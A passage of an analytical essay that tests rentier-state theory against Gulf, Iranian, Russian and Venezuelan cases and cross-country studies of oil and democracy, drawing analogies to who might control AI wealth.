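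*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), by Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, asks why people put up with a ruler who robs nearly everyone. Imagine that coffee growers and miners could remove such a ruler, but only by acting together, and that each group would gain G from doing it. If the growers propose a revolt, the ruler can try to bribe the miners with outside income, Z, and the proceeds of a punitive tax on the growers, T. The bribe works if

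Z + T ≥ G

If removing the ruler is worth 200 million dollars to the miners and the punitive tax on the growers would raise 80 million, the ruler cannot pay the miners enough and falls. With another 150 million from oil, the ruler can offer 230 million, and the miners accept. The growers foresee this and never propose the revolt, so the ruler goes on robbing both groups without ever paying the bribe. Mobutu Sese Seko's rule in Zaire was one of the paper's cases.

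In Beblawi's Kuwait, the ruler bought loyalty by sharing the oil money with a large part of the citizenry. In this example, the oil money protects the ruler without being spent. But this assumes that the growers and miners would not get the oil income after a successful revolt. If they expected to share it, they would gain more from removing the ruler, who would then have to offer a larger bribe.

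### Opposition in Iran, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait

The strongest counterexample was already known when Beblawi and Luciani published their book. In the late 1970s the shah of Iran had a huge oil income, a large army that had not lost a war and a feared secret police. *Oil and state in the political economy of Iran, 1942-1979* (Mousavi 1996) describes a state that controlled political groups and was independent of social pressures. That state collapsed in February 1979, after about a year of mass protests and strikes.

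In *Rentier State and Shi'a Islam in the Iranian Revolution* (1982), the American sociologist Theda Skocpol agreed that oil had freed the shah's government from its society, and argued that this was why it fell. The shah had not needed a landed class or a mass party to raise revenue, so no such group had strong reasons to defend the monarchy in a crisis. Meanwhile, the bazaar merchants and Shi'a clergy had kept their own money and networks. The opposition met in mosques, and merchants helped support strikers.

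On this account, rentier theory was right that the shah could ignore society and wrong that spending would make people loyal. Iran is an imperfect test, because a steadier oil income might have kept the shah in power longer. Still, the government was far from bankrupt when it fell. In the formal models, a solvent government falls only if the ruler miscalculates or the opposition is unusually well organised.

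Okruhlik makes a related argument about Saudi Arabia, where the monarchy survived. Okruhlik writes that "money does not spend itself" and that officials' choices about where to send it created opponents. The Shi'a of the Eastern Province worked in the oil industry but had few schools and hospitals. They rioted in 1979 and 1980, and development money arrived only afterwards. When oil income fell in the mid-1980s, the government halted most construction but kept funding religious universities, hoping to strengthen its Islamic credentials. By the early 1990s these enrolled a quarter of all university students. Early opposition to the royal family formed at these universities, which also had libraries, computers and fax machines.

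The Gulf crisis and war of 1990 and 1991 brought the complaints into the open. In November 1990, 43 businessmen asked King Fahd for political reform. In May 1991, 453 religious scholars, judges and professors signed a much blunter petition that called for a consultative assembly, fair courts and a redistribution of wealth. The king had critics arrested, but he also cancelled two years of mortgage payments, at a cost of more than a billion dollars, and cut the car registration fee from 280 dollars to 80. In 1992 he announced a consultative council, which he would appoint and could dissolve.

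Opponents won some money and a weak council, but no power to remove anyone from office. They wanted predictable rules more than democracy, and the royal family kept control. Okruhlik's evidence counts against the claim that rents make people quiet, but much less against the claim that rents help rulers survive, which matters more for whether officials escape their citizens' control.

Kuwait is harder to fit into the theory. In *Kuwait*, al Khouri (2008) reports that oil's share of government revenue rose from 88.7% in the 2003–04 fiscal year to 93.2% in 2007–08. Yet Kuwait held a lively parliamentary election in May 2008 with 70% turnout, and members of parliament summoned ministers to answer questions about corruption. A simple reading of rentier theory would have predicted that politics would become more autocratic. One explanation is that families who were powerful before oil kept some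 of their influence.

Kuwaitis had a real voice under an oil-funded government, but the government could take it away. Their parliament could obstruct the ruling family but could not replace it. Emirs suspended the parliament from 1976 to 1981, from 1986 to 1992, and again in May 2024, this time for up to four years.

### Late rentierism

Gray tries to save the theory by dropping its claim that rentier states are autonomous. In Gray's account, the Gulf monarchies entered a period of "late rentierism" in about 1990. They still lived on external rents and refused to give up real power. But they paid more attention to what their citizens wanted, set up weak legislatures, tolerated satellite television and the internet, and opened their economies while still protecting favoured businesses. Some of this happened while oil income was rising, so a shortage of money can't fully explain the changes.

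The revision describes the Gulf better than the original theory, but it is harder to prove wrong. Beblawi's version implies that citizens of a rich oil state will have little political voice, and Kuwait's parliament counts against it. Under the revision, a late rentier state may hold elections or ban them, and may liberalise its economy or protect it, so it is difficult to say what a government would have to do, short of losing power, to contradict the theory.

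Gray, writing around 2010, reports that Saudi Arabia's population had roughly doubled since 1980 and that oil income per person had never returned to its 1970s level. Official unemployment was about 11%, but Gray thought the true rate was 15 to 20% or more, and higher still among the young. Many of the unemployed wanted professional or managerial work, and the oil industry needed few workers of any kind. The expenditure policy Luciani described was no longer enough, because the government now needed private companies to hire its citizens.

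## Merchants, oligarchs and oil engineers under governments that kept the rents

Before oil, Kuwait's ruler supported himself and his government with customs duties, taxes and loans from merchant families, who traded by sea and financed the pearl fleet. These families had chosen the Al Sabah as rulers in the eighteenth century. Once an oil company began to pay the ruler, he no longer needed the merchants' money.

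Kuwaiti merchants, Russian oil magnates and Venezuelan engineers lived under the governments they bargained with, as most owners and developers of AI do today. The foreign oil companies could appeal to their own governments and had fields in other countries, so their fight over the concessions is a less useful guide to who might control AI wealth than these domestic disputes.

### The merchants of Kuwait and Qatar

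In 1909 Kuwait's merchants could still force the ruler to back down. After Sheikh Mubarak raised customs duties several times, some leading merchants moved to Qatar and Bahrain in protest. A merchant who left could take many of the pearl divers along, depriving the ruler of the revenue from their work. *The merchant elite and parliamentary politics in Kuwait* (Nosova 2016) reports that Mubarak cancelled the new taxes and wrote to the dissidents personally to invite them back. Bates and Lien's argument predicts such concessions to taxpayers who can take their business elsewhere.

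By the 1930s the merchants' threat to leave had lost most of its force. Japanese cultured pearls had ruined the pearl trade, and from 1934 an oil concession gave Sheikh Ahmad a regular income, of which he kept up to 80%. The merchants turned to politics, and in June 1938 the leading families elected a Legislative Assembly, headed by the ruler's rival within the Al Sabah. In six months it reformed the courts, the schools and public finance. When the assembly tried to take control of the oil concession, the ruler dissolved it. Members of a successor council clashed with the police, and one person died. Others went to prison or into exile. The merchants had few allies because they had kept the movement to themselves. The assembly had no Shi'a members, and the Bedouin stayed loyal to the ruler.

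*Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (Crystal 1990) describes what followed in Kuwait and Qatar as a tacit exchange in which the merchants withdrew from formal politics and the rulers kept them rich. Crystal argues that Kuwait's ruler replaced his merchant allies with supporters in the wider population and with his own relatives, whom earlier rulers had kept out of government.

The merchants had to press for their share of the bargain. When the government began to buy land at inflated prices, the ruling family received over 60% of the money paid out from 1951 to 1953, and in 1953 the merchants got about a tenth. The merchants complained to the new ruler, Abdullah al-Salim, who had headed the 1938 assembly. By 1961, according to figures Nosova cites, merchants were 79% of the beneficiaries of the purchases.

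Merchants also profited from money that the state gave to other people. *Ruling Families and Business Elites in the Gulf Monarchies* (Kamrava, Nonneman and colleagues, 2016) explains that governments restricted import licences to benefit established merchants. Government clerks therefore spent much of their salaries on goods that only a few families could import. Merchants could still collect a share of nearly everything the budget paid for, even after losing all influence over it.

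Nosova doubts that Kuwait's merchants really withdrew from politics. Many financed the Arab nationalists of the 1950s, who demanded an elected assembly, and merchants held almost half the seats in the body that wrote the 1962 constitution. Some families joined the opposition again in 1989 and 2011. This is good evidence against the idea that rent kept merchants out of politics. It is weaker evidence against Crystal's point about dependence, because the merchants of the 1950s were asking for a share of the ruler's money, whereas in 1909 they had been withholding their own.

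Business families still won some narrower disputes. In Bahrain in 2008 and 2009, the crown prince's economic board proposed labour reforms that employers disliked. The employers lobbied the prime minister, another member of the ruling family, and with his help against the crown prince they got the government to weaken the reforms.

The merchants lost ground in the larger matter of who owned the economy. The rulers of Kuwait and Oman had promised to keep their relatives out of business, while the ruler of Qatar, where the merchants were fewer and weaker, made no such promise. By 2016 members of the ruling family were major investors in all six Gulf monarchies, including Kuwait and Oman. A ruler who doesn't need the merchants' money loses little by breaking a promise to them. The merchants could not turn to the public for help either. Gulf firms pay almost no tax and employ few citizens, and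 Hertog (2013) concludes in *The Private Sector and Reform in the Gulf Cooperation Council* that business and the rest of society mostly compete for the same state money.

### Kuwait and the Emirates

*A Nation of Bureaucrats* (Herb 2009) compares Kuwait with the United Arab Emirates to explain why private business did better in the UAE, where citizens had less say in government. Most Kuwaiti citizens work for the state. Suppose an investor wants to build a hotel on public land. The hotel will pay little tax and hire mostly foreigners, so a Kuwaiti teacher gains almost nothing from it and may lose access to part of the coast. Kuwait's parliament represented voters like this teacher and had a reputation for obstructing private-sector growth.

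Obstructing a deal with a foreign company could be expensive. In December 2008 Kuwait's government cancelled a petrochemicals venture worth about 17 billion dollars with the American company Dow Chemical, after members of parliament attacked the deal. Arbitrators later ordered the Kuwaiti side to compensate Dow, which received about 2.2 billion dollars in 2013.

In the Emirates, citizens have little political voice, and policy follows the interests of capitalists, above all the ruling families. A hotel is unlikely to have trouble getting a permit if a ruler's brother owns the land and a share in the business. Kamrava and colleagues describe how Mohammed bin Zayed, then Abu Dhabi's crown prince and now the country's president, chaired the state investment company Mubadala, while a brother ran two other state funds as well as private holdings. Because the most important officials are themselves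 capital owners, much as Beblawi expected, it makes little sense to ask whether officials dominate capital owners here. The old merchant families have to fit in with these officials' plans.

The comparison covers only two countries, and oil may explain part of the difference. In an interview for Arab Times' *The Gulf's shift away from oil is slow* (2026), Herb called the Emirates a partial exception to the Gulf's continuing dependence on oil, and said Dubai and Ras Al Khaimah work harder at diversifying because they can't rely on oil wealth. A ruler with little oil needs businesses to do well, with or without a parliament. In 2024, Kuwait's emir also suspended parliament, the institution on which Herb's comparison depends.

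### Yukos

Russia's richest businessmen, the oligarchs, had an understanding with Vladimir Putin that resembled the one in Kuwait. From 2000 they could expect to keep the companies they had acquired in the privatisations of the 1990s if they stayed out of politics. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, whose bank had paid about 310 million dollars for control of the oil company Yukos, nevertheless financed opposition parties and complained to Putin's face about official corruption. Yukos's allies in parliament had also resisted higher oil taxes, so the company had some influence over how the state and the owners split the profits. By 2002 Yukos was Russia's largest oil and gas company and one of the ten largest in the world by market value, according to IISD's *Awards and Decisions* (2014).

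Police arrested Khodorkovsky on 25 October 2003, and he spent the next ten years in prison. The tax authorities claimed more than 30 billion dollars from Yukos, according to the law-firm website International Arbitration Attorney. Courts froze the company's assets, which made it harder for Yukos to sell them to pay the claims. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, the subsidiary that pumped most of Yukos's oil. A little-known firm registered weeks earlier won with a bid of about 9.4 billion dollars, and the state oil company Rosneft bought it within days. Yukos was bankrupt by August 2006, and Rosneft and the state gas company Gazprom acquired what remained.

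Yukos's owners had nothing to withhold from the government, because the wells were in Siberia and the workers stayed on and took their wages from Rosneft. The other oligarchs didn't defend Khodorkovsky, and most Russians thought he had paid far too little for Yukos.

Officials could collect the oil money without seizing Yukos. In 2004 a new tax scale took from every oil company nearly 90 cents of each dollar earned above a price of $25 a barrel. But taxes alone would have left Khodorkovsky free to decide where Yukos built pipelines, which foreigners could buy its shares and which parties it financed. Residual control of the fields moved to Rosneft, whose chairman from 2004, Igor Sechin, was also deputy head of Putin's staff.

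Russian oil output grew by about 9% in 2004 but by less than 3% in 2005, and the seizure probably contributed to the slowdown. Higher taxes and the end of easy gains from old Soviet fields also contributed, and nobody can say with confidence how much of the slowdown came from investors' fear that their companies might be seized next.

Yukos's former majority shareholders took Russia to arbitration in 2005 and asked for at least 114 billion dollars. In July 2014 the tribunal found that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, rather than to collect tax, as Mondaq's *Historic Award in the Yukos Majority Shareholders Arbitration* sets out. It awarded the shareholders 50 billion dollars, after assessing the loss at 66.7 billion and deducting a quarter because Yukos had abused tax havens inside Russia. The European Court of Human Rights had held in 2011 that Russia treated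 Yukos unlawfully in several ways, but it did not accept that the tax case was a political pretext.

A Dutch court set the award aside in 2016 and higher courts reinstated it. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal on 17 October 2025, when the debt exceeded 65 billion dollars with interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025).

Russia has not paid, so the shareholders have to find Russian property abroad that a court will let them seize. Prime's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026) reports that in October 2026 two of the shareholder companies were asking Belgian courts for access to Russian assets held at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. Another claimant, Yukos Capital, is trying to use Finnish assets to collect a separate award of 4.3 billion euros. Kommersant's *Yle сообщила о попытках взыскать с РФ и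 «Газпрома» в Финляндии* (2026) cites an estimate by the Finnish broadcaster Yle that creditors there will probably not recover most of their money, because Finland has too few Russian assets to seize. Kuwait paid Dow within about a year of the final ruling, presumably because it had other ventures with the company and large investments abroad. The law protected Dow much better than it protected Yukos's owners, who faced a government that had already decided to accept the damage to its reputation.

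### The detentions in Riyadh

Saudi Arabia's rulers took a large amount of property from their own business elite in only a few months. On 4 November 2017 King Salman created an anti-corruption committee under his son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Within hours security forces began detaining princes, ministers and businessmen, many of whom they held in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. The detainees included Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, the best-known Saudi investor, and Bakr bin Laden, the chairman of the country's largest construction group. Officials froze bank accounts and negotiated with the detainees one at a time.

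In January 2018 the attorney general valued the settlements at more than 400 billion riyals, or about 106 billion dollars, in property, shares and cash. Much less arrived as money, and that October the finance minister expected to collect about 13 billion dollars during the year. The government published neither the evidence nor the terms, so outsiders cannot check the total or tell how many detainees were corrupt. Newspapers reported that guards had beaten some detainees, which the government denied.

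Alwaleed held large stakes in foreign companies, including Citigroup and Twitter. By Bates and Lien's reasoning, such mobile wealth should have given him some bargaining power, but he was in Riyadh and could not leave until he agreed to a settlement. Bin Laden's group was even more exposed because it depended on government contracts, and the state took over more than a third of its shares.

Several of the detainees were royals. Kamrava and colleagues observe that many Saudi princes had gone into business from the 1990s because they were unlikely to get senior political office. Their companies made them rich but gave them no way to resist the relatives who did hold office.

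The crown prince's government may have lost private investment because of the detentions, but the size of the loss is hard to establish. Foreign direct investment in Saudi Arabia fell steeply in 2017, but most of that year had passed before the first arrest.

### The engineers of PDVSA and Aramco

Officials in Moscow and Riyadh could do without the owners because other people kept the wells and building sites running, but in Venezuela the people who ran the wells were the ones who opposed the government.

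The managers and engineers of Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), the state company that took over the oil industry in 1976, came from the foreign oil companies. They thought politicians were bad for the business. In the 1980s and 1990s they bought refineries in the United States and Europe, which also made some of the profit harder for ministers in Caracas to take. Hugo Chávez, elected president in 1998, wanted the money and wanted PDVSA to stick to its OPEC quota.

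In February 2002 Chávez appointed a new board, and in April, after weeks of protests by managers, he dismissed several executives on live television. Days later people were killed at an opposition march, and a group of military officers removed him from office. Other military units brought him back within two days. He then gave the executives their jobs back, which suggests he still thought he needed them.

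On 2 December 2002 the main business federation and trade union confederation called a general strike to force Chávez to resign or hold an early election. Most of PDVSA's managers and professional staff joined, and tanker captains dropped anchor. A joint venture with an American contractor that ran PDVSA's computer systems also stopped work, and the remaining staff had to run some operations by hand. Output fell from about 3 million barrels a day to well under 1 million in January.

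Chávez outlasted the strike. Soldiers took control of the tankers and guarded the refineries, while retired employees, contractors and workers who had not joined the strike slowly restarted production. The government imported petrol and drew on its foreign reserves. The shopkeepers and factory owners who had joined the strike were losing their own money every day they stayed closed, and most had reopened by early February. The government then dismissed about 18,000 PDVSA employees, close to half the workforce.

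The strike and its aftermath helped to shrink the economy by nearly 8% in 2003. By independent estimates, output recovered only to about 2.5 million barrels a day, though the government reported more than 3 million. Chávez still gained more than he lost. PDVSA now paid for clinics, schools and subsidised food directly, and he won a recall referendum in August 2004 with 59% of the vote. The rise in the oil price then more than made up for the lost output. Daily output of 3 million barrels was worth 66 million dollars at the 2002 average price of about 22 dollars a barrel, while 2.4 million barrels were worth 209 million at about 87 dollars in 2008.

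Venezuela's old fields lose pressure quickly, so they need constant drilling and repair by people who know them. Some of those people had left for Colombia, where former PDVSA executives helped build the country's largest private oil producer. Venezuelan output fell slowly for a decade, then collapsed to less than 1 million barrels a day in 2019. The dismissals can explain only part of this. American sanctions also contributed from 2017, as did the government's decisions to spend money that the fields needed and to give senior jobs to loyalists and generals. But the dismissals had left few people inside PDVSA who could have resisted those decisions.

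Saudi Arabia's rulers, by contrast, kept Aramco's American managers, its hiring by examination and its separate budget after the government finished buying the company in 1980. Ali al-Naimi, who had started there as an office boy, became the company's first Saudi president in 1984. The government could have handed the industry to Petromin, a state oil company it had founded in 1962. Petromin turned out to be badly run, and in 1993 Aramco took over most of its former refineries. When drones and missiles knocked out more than 5 million barrels a day of Saudi production in September 2019, Aramco restored the supply within weeks.

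Aramco decides how to produce oil, but the rulers decide how much to produce, what to do with the income and who runs the company. In 2019 they replaced its chairman, Khalid al-Falih, a career Aramco man, with the head of the sovereign wealth fund. In January 2024 they told the company to abandon a plan to raise its capacity from 12 to 13 million barrels a day, and it did.

So the Saudi rulers had everything that Chávez won in 2003, and they kept their engineers too. Restraint doesn't fully explain this. Aramco's managers had never tried to bring down the government, and the government was as harsh as Chávez when the company's workers challenged it. Most of Aramco's Saudi workers went on strike in 1953, and after a second wave of protest in 1956 the king banned strikes and had the organisers arrested. The Saudi managers who later rose through the company knew how the government punished political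 opposition. Chávez inherited a company whose managers had been making their own policy for twenty years, and he might have lost the presidency if he had left them in place.

### Saudi officials against each other

A government that can defeat its merchants and engineers may still fail to coordinate its own ministries. Hertog argues in *Princes, Brokers, and Bureaucrats* that oil money split the Saudi state into separate fiefdoms. Between the 1950s and the early 1980s, a few senior royals built up organisations with little regard for what the others were doing, because oil paid for all of them. The defence and interior ministries, the National Guard and the religious bureaucracy became what Hertog calls states within the state. Information and orders passed between each organisation and its royal patron, but seldom from one organisation to another.

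A shortage of money might have forced the royals to merge some of these bodies. Saudi Arabia had no parliament or ruling party that might have made them cooperate.

Hertog tests the argument on Saudi reforms from the late 1990s onwards, which had mixed results. If rents simply corrupted the whole state, all the reforms should have gone badly, and the most corrupt agencies should have done worst. The government changed its trade laws quickly to join the World Trade Organization in 2005 and privatised its telephone company smoothly. But an honest, well-staffed new agency for foreign investors struggled because investors also needed permits from other parts of the bureaucracy. Plans to move Saudis into private jobs also faltered, though nearly everyone at the top supported them.

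Rulers had even less control over lower-level officials. The state had hired many people to keep them content, and a clerk with a guaranteed job had little reason to enforce a rule against a cousin or a friend. Hertog concludes that oil money left society without organised groups that could influence policy, but gave individuals many small ways to get around policies once rulers had made them.

This division of the state limits what "officials prevail" can mean. The Saudi rulers could take a construction company within weeks, but they could not get several ministries to process an investor's papers. The division also protected the princes from each other for decades, since a prince with his own armed force was hard to dismiss. Hertog's book appeared before Mohammed bin Salman changed this. He took over the defence ministry in 2015, and in June 2017 the king removed the crown prince who ran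 the interior ministry. On the night of the November detentions, the king also dismissed the commander of the National Guard, Prince Miteb bin Abdullah, who was among those arrested. Removing Miteb may have mattered more to Mohammed bin Salman than the money, because Miteb was the last rival in the family with troops.

### Why officials kept winning

In each confrontation, officials could manage without their opponents for longer than their opponents could without the state. Oil money let officials hold out longer, although Chávez survived two months with hardly any of it. Even the engineers at PDVSA, who had by far the most control over their government's income, gave up before the government did.

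Money was of little use to officials unless the police and soldiers obeyed them. Chávez's opponents came closest to winning in April 2002, when part of the army changed sides. The engineers' strike eight months later did not come as close. In Kuwait in 1938, in Moscow and in Riyadh, the security forces followed orders.

These cases are well known because the confrontations were dramatic. Owners and experts would probably do better in a random sample of disputes. A dispute doesn't become famous when an owner persuades a minister over dinner to drop a tax increase, or when a president takes an engineer's advice because nobody else understands the field. PDVSA's managers got their way for most of the two decades before Chávez, with little notice outside Venezuela.

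## Testing the theory with data, 2001 to 2023

Beblawi, Luciani and their followers built rentier theory mostly on the Middle East, where nearly every government was autocratic whether or not it had oil. From 2001, political scientists tested the theory on worldwide data, and some later ran experiments on how people respond to taxes. Nearly all of this research is about whether oil money frees rulers from their citizens. The main result that bears on owners is that oil seems to have protected autocrats only after governments took the profits from oil companies.

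### Oil exports and democracy

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Ross scored each government from 0 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic) and measured oil wealth by fuel exports as a share of GDP. He tested whether countries with more oil wealth were less democratic five years later than expected from their income, the Muslim share of their population, their membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and their earlier democracy score.

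A country that depended on oil exports as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria would lose about 1.5 points. The same amount of oil lowered the score more in a poor country. In a country of 20 million people with an income of $800 a head, a new field producing $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points after five years, compared with only 0.16 points if income were $8,000 a head. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits the theory, since farming produces little rent and employs many people.

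Ross also checked whether low taxes explained the result. Governments that got ten percentage points more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales scored about 0.2 points higher on democracy. But allowing for taxes shrank the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Military spending explained even less. On these figures, low taxes explain at most a small part of why oil states are undemocratic.

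Exports are a questionable measure of oil wealth, because a poor country uses little of its own oil and exports the rest. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, points out that the United States produced more oil per person than Nigeria but consumed it at home. So the measure may partly reflect the effects of poverty, even after researchers adjust for income.

More seriously, a footnote in the 2001 article reports that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when Ross compared each country only with itself over time. The original result may therefore reflect permanent differences between countries rather than an effect of oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have had an absolute monarchy even without oil. But few countries changed much in both oil wealth and government over the 27 years studied, so the stricter test could easily have missed a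 real effect.

### Why the 1970s matter

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to fix this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by using a much longer record, from 1800 to 2006, which let them compare countries before and after they grew rich in oil or minerals. They plotted resource income against democracy in 53 countries that relied on such income. As resource income rose, democracy declined in eight of them, improved in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. In a statistical model of 163 countries, more oil was associated with slightly more democracy. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

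Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the conclusion holds only until the 1970s. Few countries produced much oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced as much as $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with at least that much oil became democratic at a rate of 1.74% a year, and the others at 1.67%. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 1.56% with oil and 3.70% without it. For autocracies that produced more than $500 worth of oil per person, it was 0.74%. At those rates, an autocracy without oil had a 56% chance of becoming democratic over those 22 years, compared with 29% for one with oil and 15% for a big producer.

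Haber and Menaldo's graphs contained only resource-rich countries, so they could not show whether those countries had democratized less than similar countries without such resources. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 while the scores of similar countries without oil rise from 20 to 50. Someone who looked only at the oil state would conclude that oil did no harm.

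Andersen and Ross also changed Haber and Menaldo's statistical model so that oil could have one effect before a break year and another after it. In outline:

change in democracy = a × oil + b × oil × after + other influences

"Oil" is oil income per person in thousands of dollars. "After" is 0 up to the break year and 1 from then on, so the effect of oil is a before the break and a + b afterwards. With the break in 1980, a is about 0.05 and b is about −0.15, so after the break an extra $1,000 per person lowers the following year's score by about 0.1 points out of 100, which is not statistically significant. With the break in 1984, the drop is about 0.3 points and is statistically significant.

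These effects build up. In a related model with the 1984 break, an extra $2,618 per person (one standard deviation) lowered the score by 4.7 points over five years, but by only one point with the 1980 break. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in these scores over time within the countries that produced oil after 1984.

They attribute the break to the nationalisations and new contracts of the 1970s. By one estimate they cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The countries had the same oil deposits, religions and histories before and after the change. If oil itself had kept them autocratic, it should have done so in the 1950s too.

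While private companies kept much of the oil money, autocrats with oil were no safer than autocrats without it. By the same reasoning, AI profits that stay with shareholders would do little to make officials less dependent on voters, and the danger would start when the government came to depend on those profits for revenue. But the oil companies were mostly foreign, and a government might depend on rich domestic companies in ways that can't be seen in the oil record.

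Evidence from diamonds gives the theory some support. In the 2015 review, Ross describes research by Andersen and Aslaksen that found kimberlite diamonds, like oil, prolonged the rule of autocrats, while alluvial diamonds could shorten it. Kimberlite diamonds come from deep rock, so reaching them takes a large mine, which a government can tax or own. Alluvial diamonds lie in gravel, where anybody with a shovel can dig them up and smuggle them out.

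Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the break. They had no reliable date for each country's takeover, so they used one break year for every country, and anything else that changed around then could have produced the same result. Oil prices had also multiplied in the 1970s, which would have made governments much richer even without nationalisation.

Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) suggests another cause, and argues that most research on oil has ignored how the major powers influence democratisation. When a superpower's aid stopped, an autocrat without oil who had relied on it might have had to accept elections, while one with oil could refuse. The dates don't settle which explanation is right. The estimated effect is largest when the data are split in the mid-1980s, before the Berlin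 Wall fell, but the years after that split include all the new democracies of the early 1990s. The two explanations are also compatible, since a ruler can refuse foreign pressure only if the oil money goes to the government.

A 2017 study by Lall makes the break itself more credible. Secretive governments publish few statistics, and the usual software drops each year in which a country's data has a gap, so many autocracies are left out of the sample. Lall filled the gaps with several sets of plausible values, based on what was known about each country, and repeated the analysis. The results supported Andersen and Ross against Haber and Menaldo.

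Haber and Menaldo also worried that causation might run the other way, because a desperate dictator might pump more oil. Ross replies that bad government usually reduces exploration. Rich democracies have about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries, so autocracies probably have more undiscovered oil, and a resource curse would tend to be harder to see in the data. The review also describes work by Prichard and colleagues, who measured governments' revenue from natural resources, which is closer to the theory than the value of the oil. They too found that this revenue helped autocracies last.

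### Latin America and the older democracies

In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy that was too large to dismiss. The association varied considerably between regions and with countries' economic and political institutions. Pooling reduces the role of chance, but it can't correct flaws that the original studies share, and many of them relied on the same few datasets. As Ross notes, researchers have defined natural resources in dozens of ways, which makes it easy to choose a measure that gives the desired answer.

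Latin America is the main exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that the region's oil-rich countries had on average been more democratic than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) also found no curse in Latin America, but found one in oil-dependent countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The curse weakened when they controlled for the rule of law. That adjustment may understate the curse, because if oil money helps a ruler corrupt the courts, comparing countries with equally good courts leaves out part of the damage.

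Dunning's *Crude Democracy* (2008) offers one of the few explanations in this literature that give capital owners a role. In a very unequal country, the rich fear democracy because the poor majority may vote to tax them. Suppose voters want schools that cost 100 million dollars. Without oil, the rich pay the full amount and may prefer a coup. If oil revenue covers 80 million, the rich pay only 20 million and find elections tolerable. Oil income can therefore make owners less hostile to democracy, even though it also lets a dictator ignore citizens.

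This works only if somebody other than the rich supplies the 80 million. Venezuela's oil belonged to the state, but AI companies belong to their shareholders, so a tax on AI profits would fall on the same people whose fear of taxation the money is supposed to calm.

Democracy may also protect a country if it is in place before the oil money arrives. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) examined 12 developing countries one at a time, because an average could hide the differences between them. They compared each country with a weighted mix of countries without big discoveries, choosing the weights so that the mix resembled the real country before its oil discovery. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect of oil.

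On average, democracy ended up 8% lower in the oil countries than in their twins. Cameroon scored −4 on a scale from −10 to 10, and its twin scored 6. India and Colombia, the only two countries that had been highly democratic before, showed no detectable effect. The comparison began in the year when discoveries peaked rather than at the first find, so some of these countries already had oil income by then.

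The twins are less convincing when their makeup is examined. Brazil's twin is 83% Portugal, whose dictatorship fell in 1974 after long colonial wars. Brazil's oil discoveries peaked in 1975, and its generals stayed in power until 1985. Most of the ten-year gap that the method attributes to Brazilian oil may just reflect the Portuguese revolution. India's twin is about half Japan and 43% Costa Rica, a mix that matches India's democracy score but little else about the country. Two countries are also too few to establish that democracies are safe.

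Some larger studies of democracies find that oil makes them more stable, and others find no effect. The clearest worldwide result is about autocracies. In Ross's data for 1960 to 2008, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico became a lasting democracy.

### Is the trouble oil or state ownership?

In *Oil Is Not a Curse* (2010), Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal argue that the problems blamed on oil come from who owns the industry. They compare five oil and gas producers that left the Soviet Union with much the same institutions and then chose different ways to run the industry.

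| Type of ownership | Who owns and runs the fields | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| State ownership with control | The state owns most of the industry and runs it, with foreigners in minor roles | Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan |
| State ownership without control | The state keeps ownership, but foreign companies run major fields under contract | Azerbaijan |
| Private domestic ownership | The country's own businesspeople hold most of the industry | Russia from the mid-1990s |
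| Private foreign ownership | Foreign companies hold most of the industry | Kazakhstan |

In Hart's terms, officials hold residual control only in the top row. Jones Luong and Weinthal wanted to explain why some of these countries developed clear rules for taxing and spending while others did not. In Turkmenistan, the same small circle ran the gas industry and the budget, so nobody needed written rules about what one owed the other. In Russia, officials needed taxes from companies whose accounts they couldn't easily check, and the owners needed to know that next year's taxes would not ruin them, so both sides gained from fixed rules. After years of unpaid taxes and improvised deals, they arrived at a new tax code with lower rates and fewer exemptions. In 2004, the government began to put part of its oil revenue into a stabilisation fund.

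Foreign owners did not have the same effect in Kazakhstan. The government could go back to them for more money, and for schools and roads, without building a tax system that reached its own citizens.

The Russian case is the most relevant to AI because most leading AI companies are also private and domestic. Jones Luong and Weinthal's argument implies that officials and owners who need each other will settle on rules that bind both. But Yukos was part of their main example, and the government destroyed it within a few years of writing the new tax code. Fixed rules were useful to officials while the officials were weak, but didn't protect an owner once officials had other ways of getting the oil.

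State ownership may also be a result of autocracy. Jones Luong and Weinthal themselves argue that leaders who faced little political competition kept the industry in state hands. If so, the lack of competition may have caused the damage that seems to come from state ownership. The outcome they study is the quality of tax and spending rules, not democracy. Kazakhstan stayed autocratic with foreign owners, and Russia became more autocratic with domestic ones. Norway has a large state oil company and is one of the most democratic countries in the world.

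Andersen and Ross see the book as consistent with their result, because in both, the harm comes from the state's role in the industry. But their result concerns who receives the money, and a government can take nearly all of it through taxes without owning any wells. Five countries are too few to show whether ownership or revenue matters more.

### Do people who pay taxes demand more?

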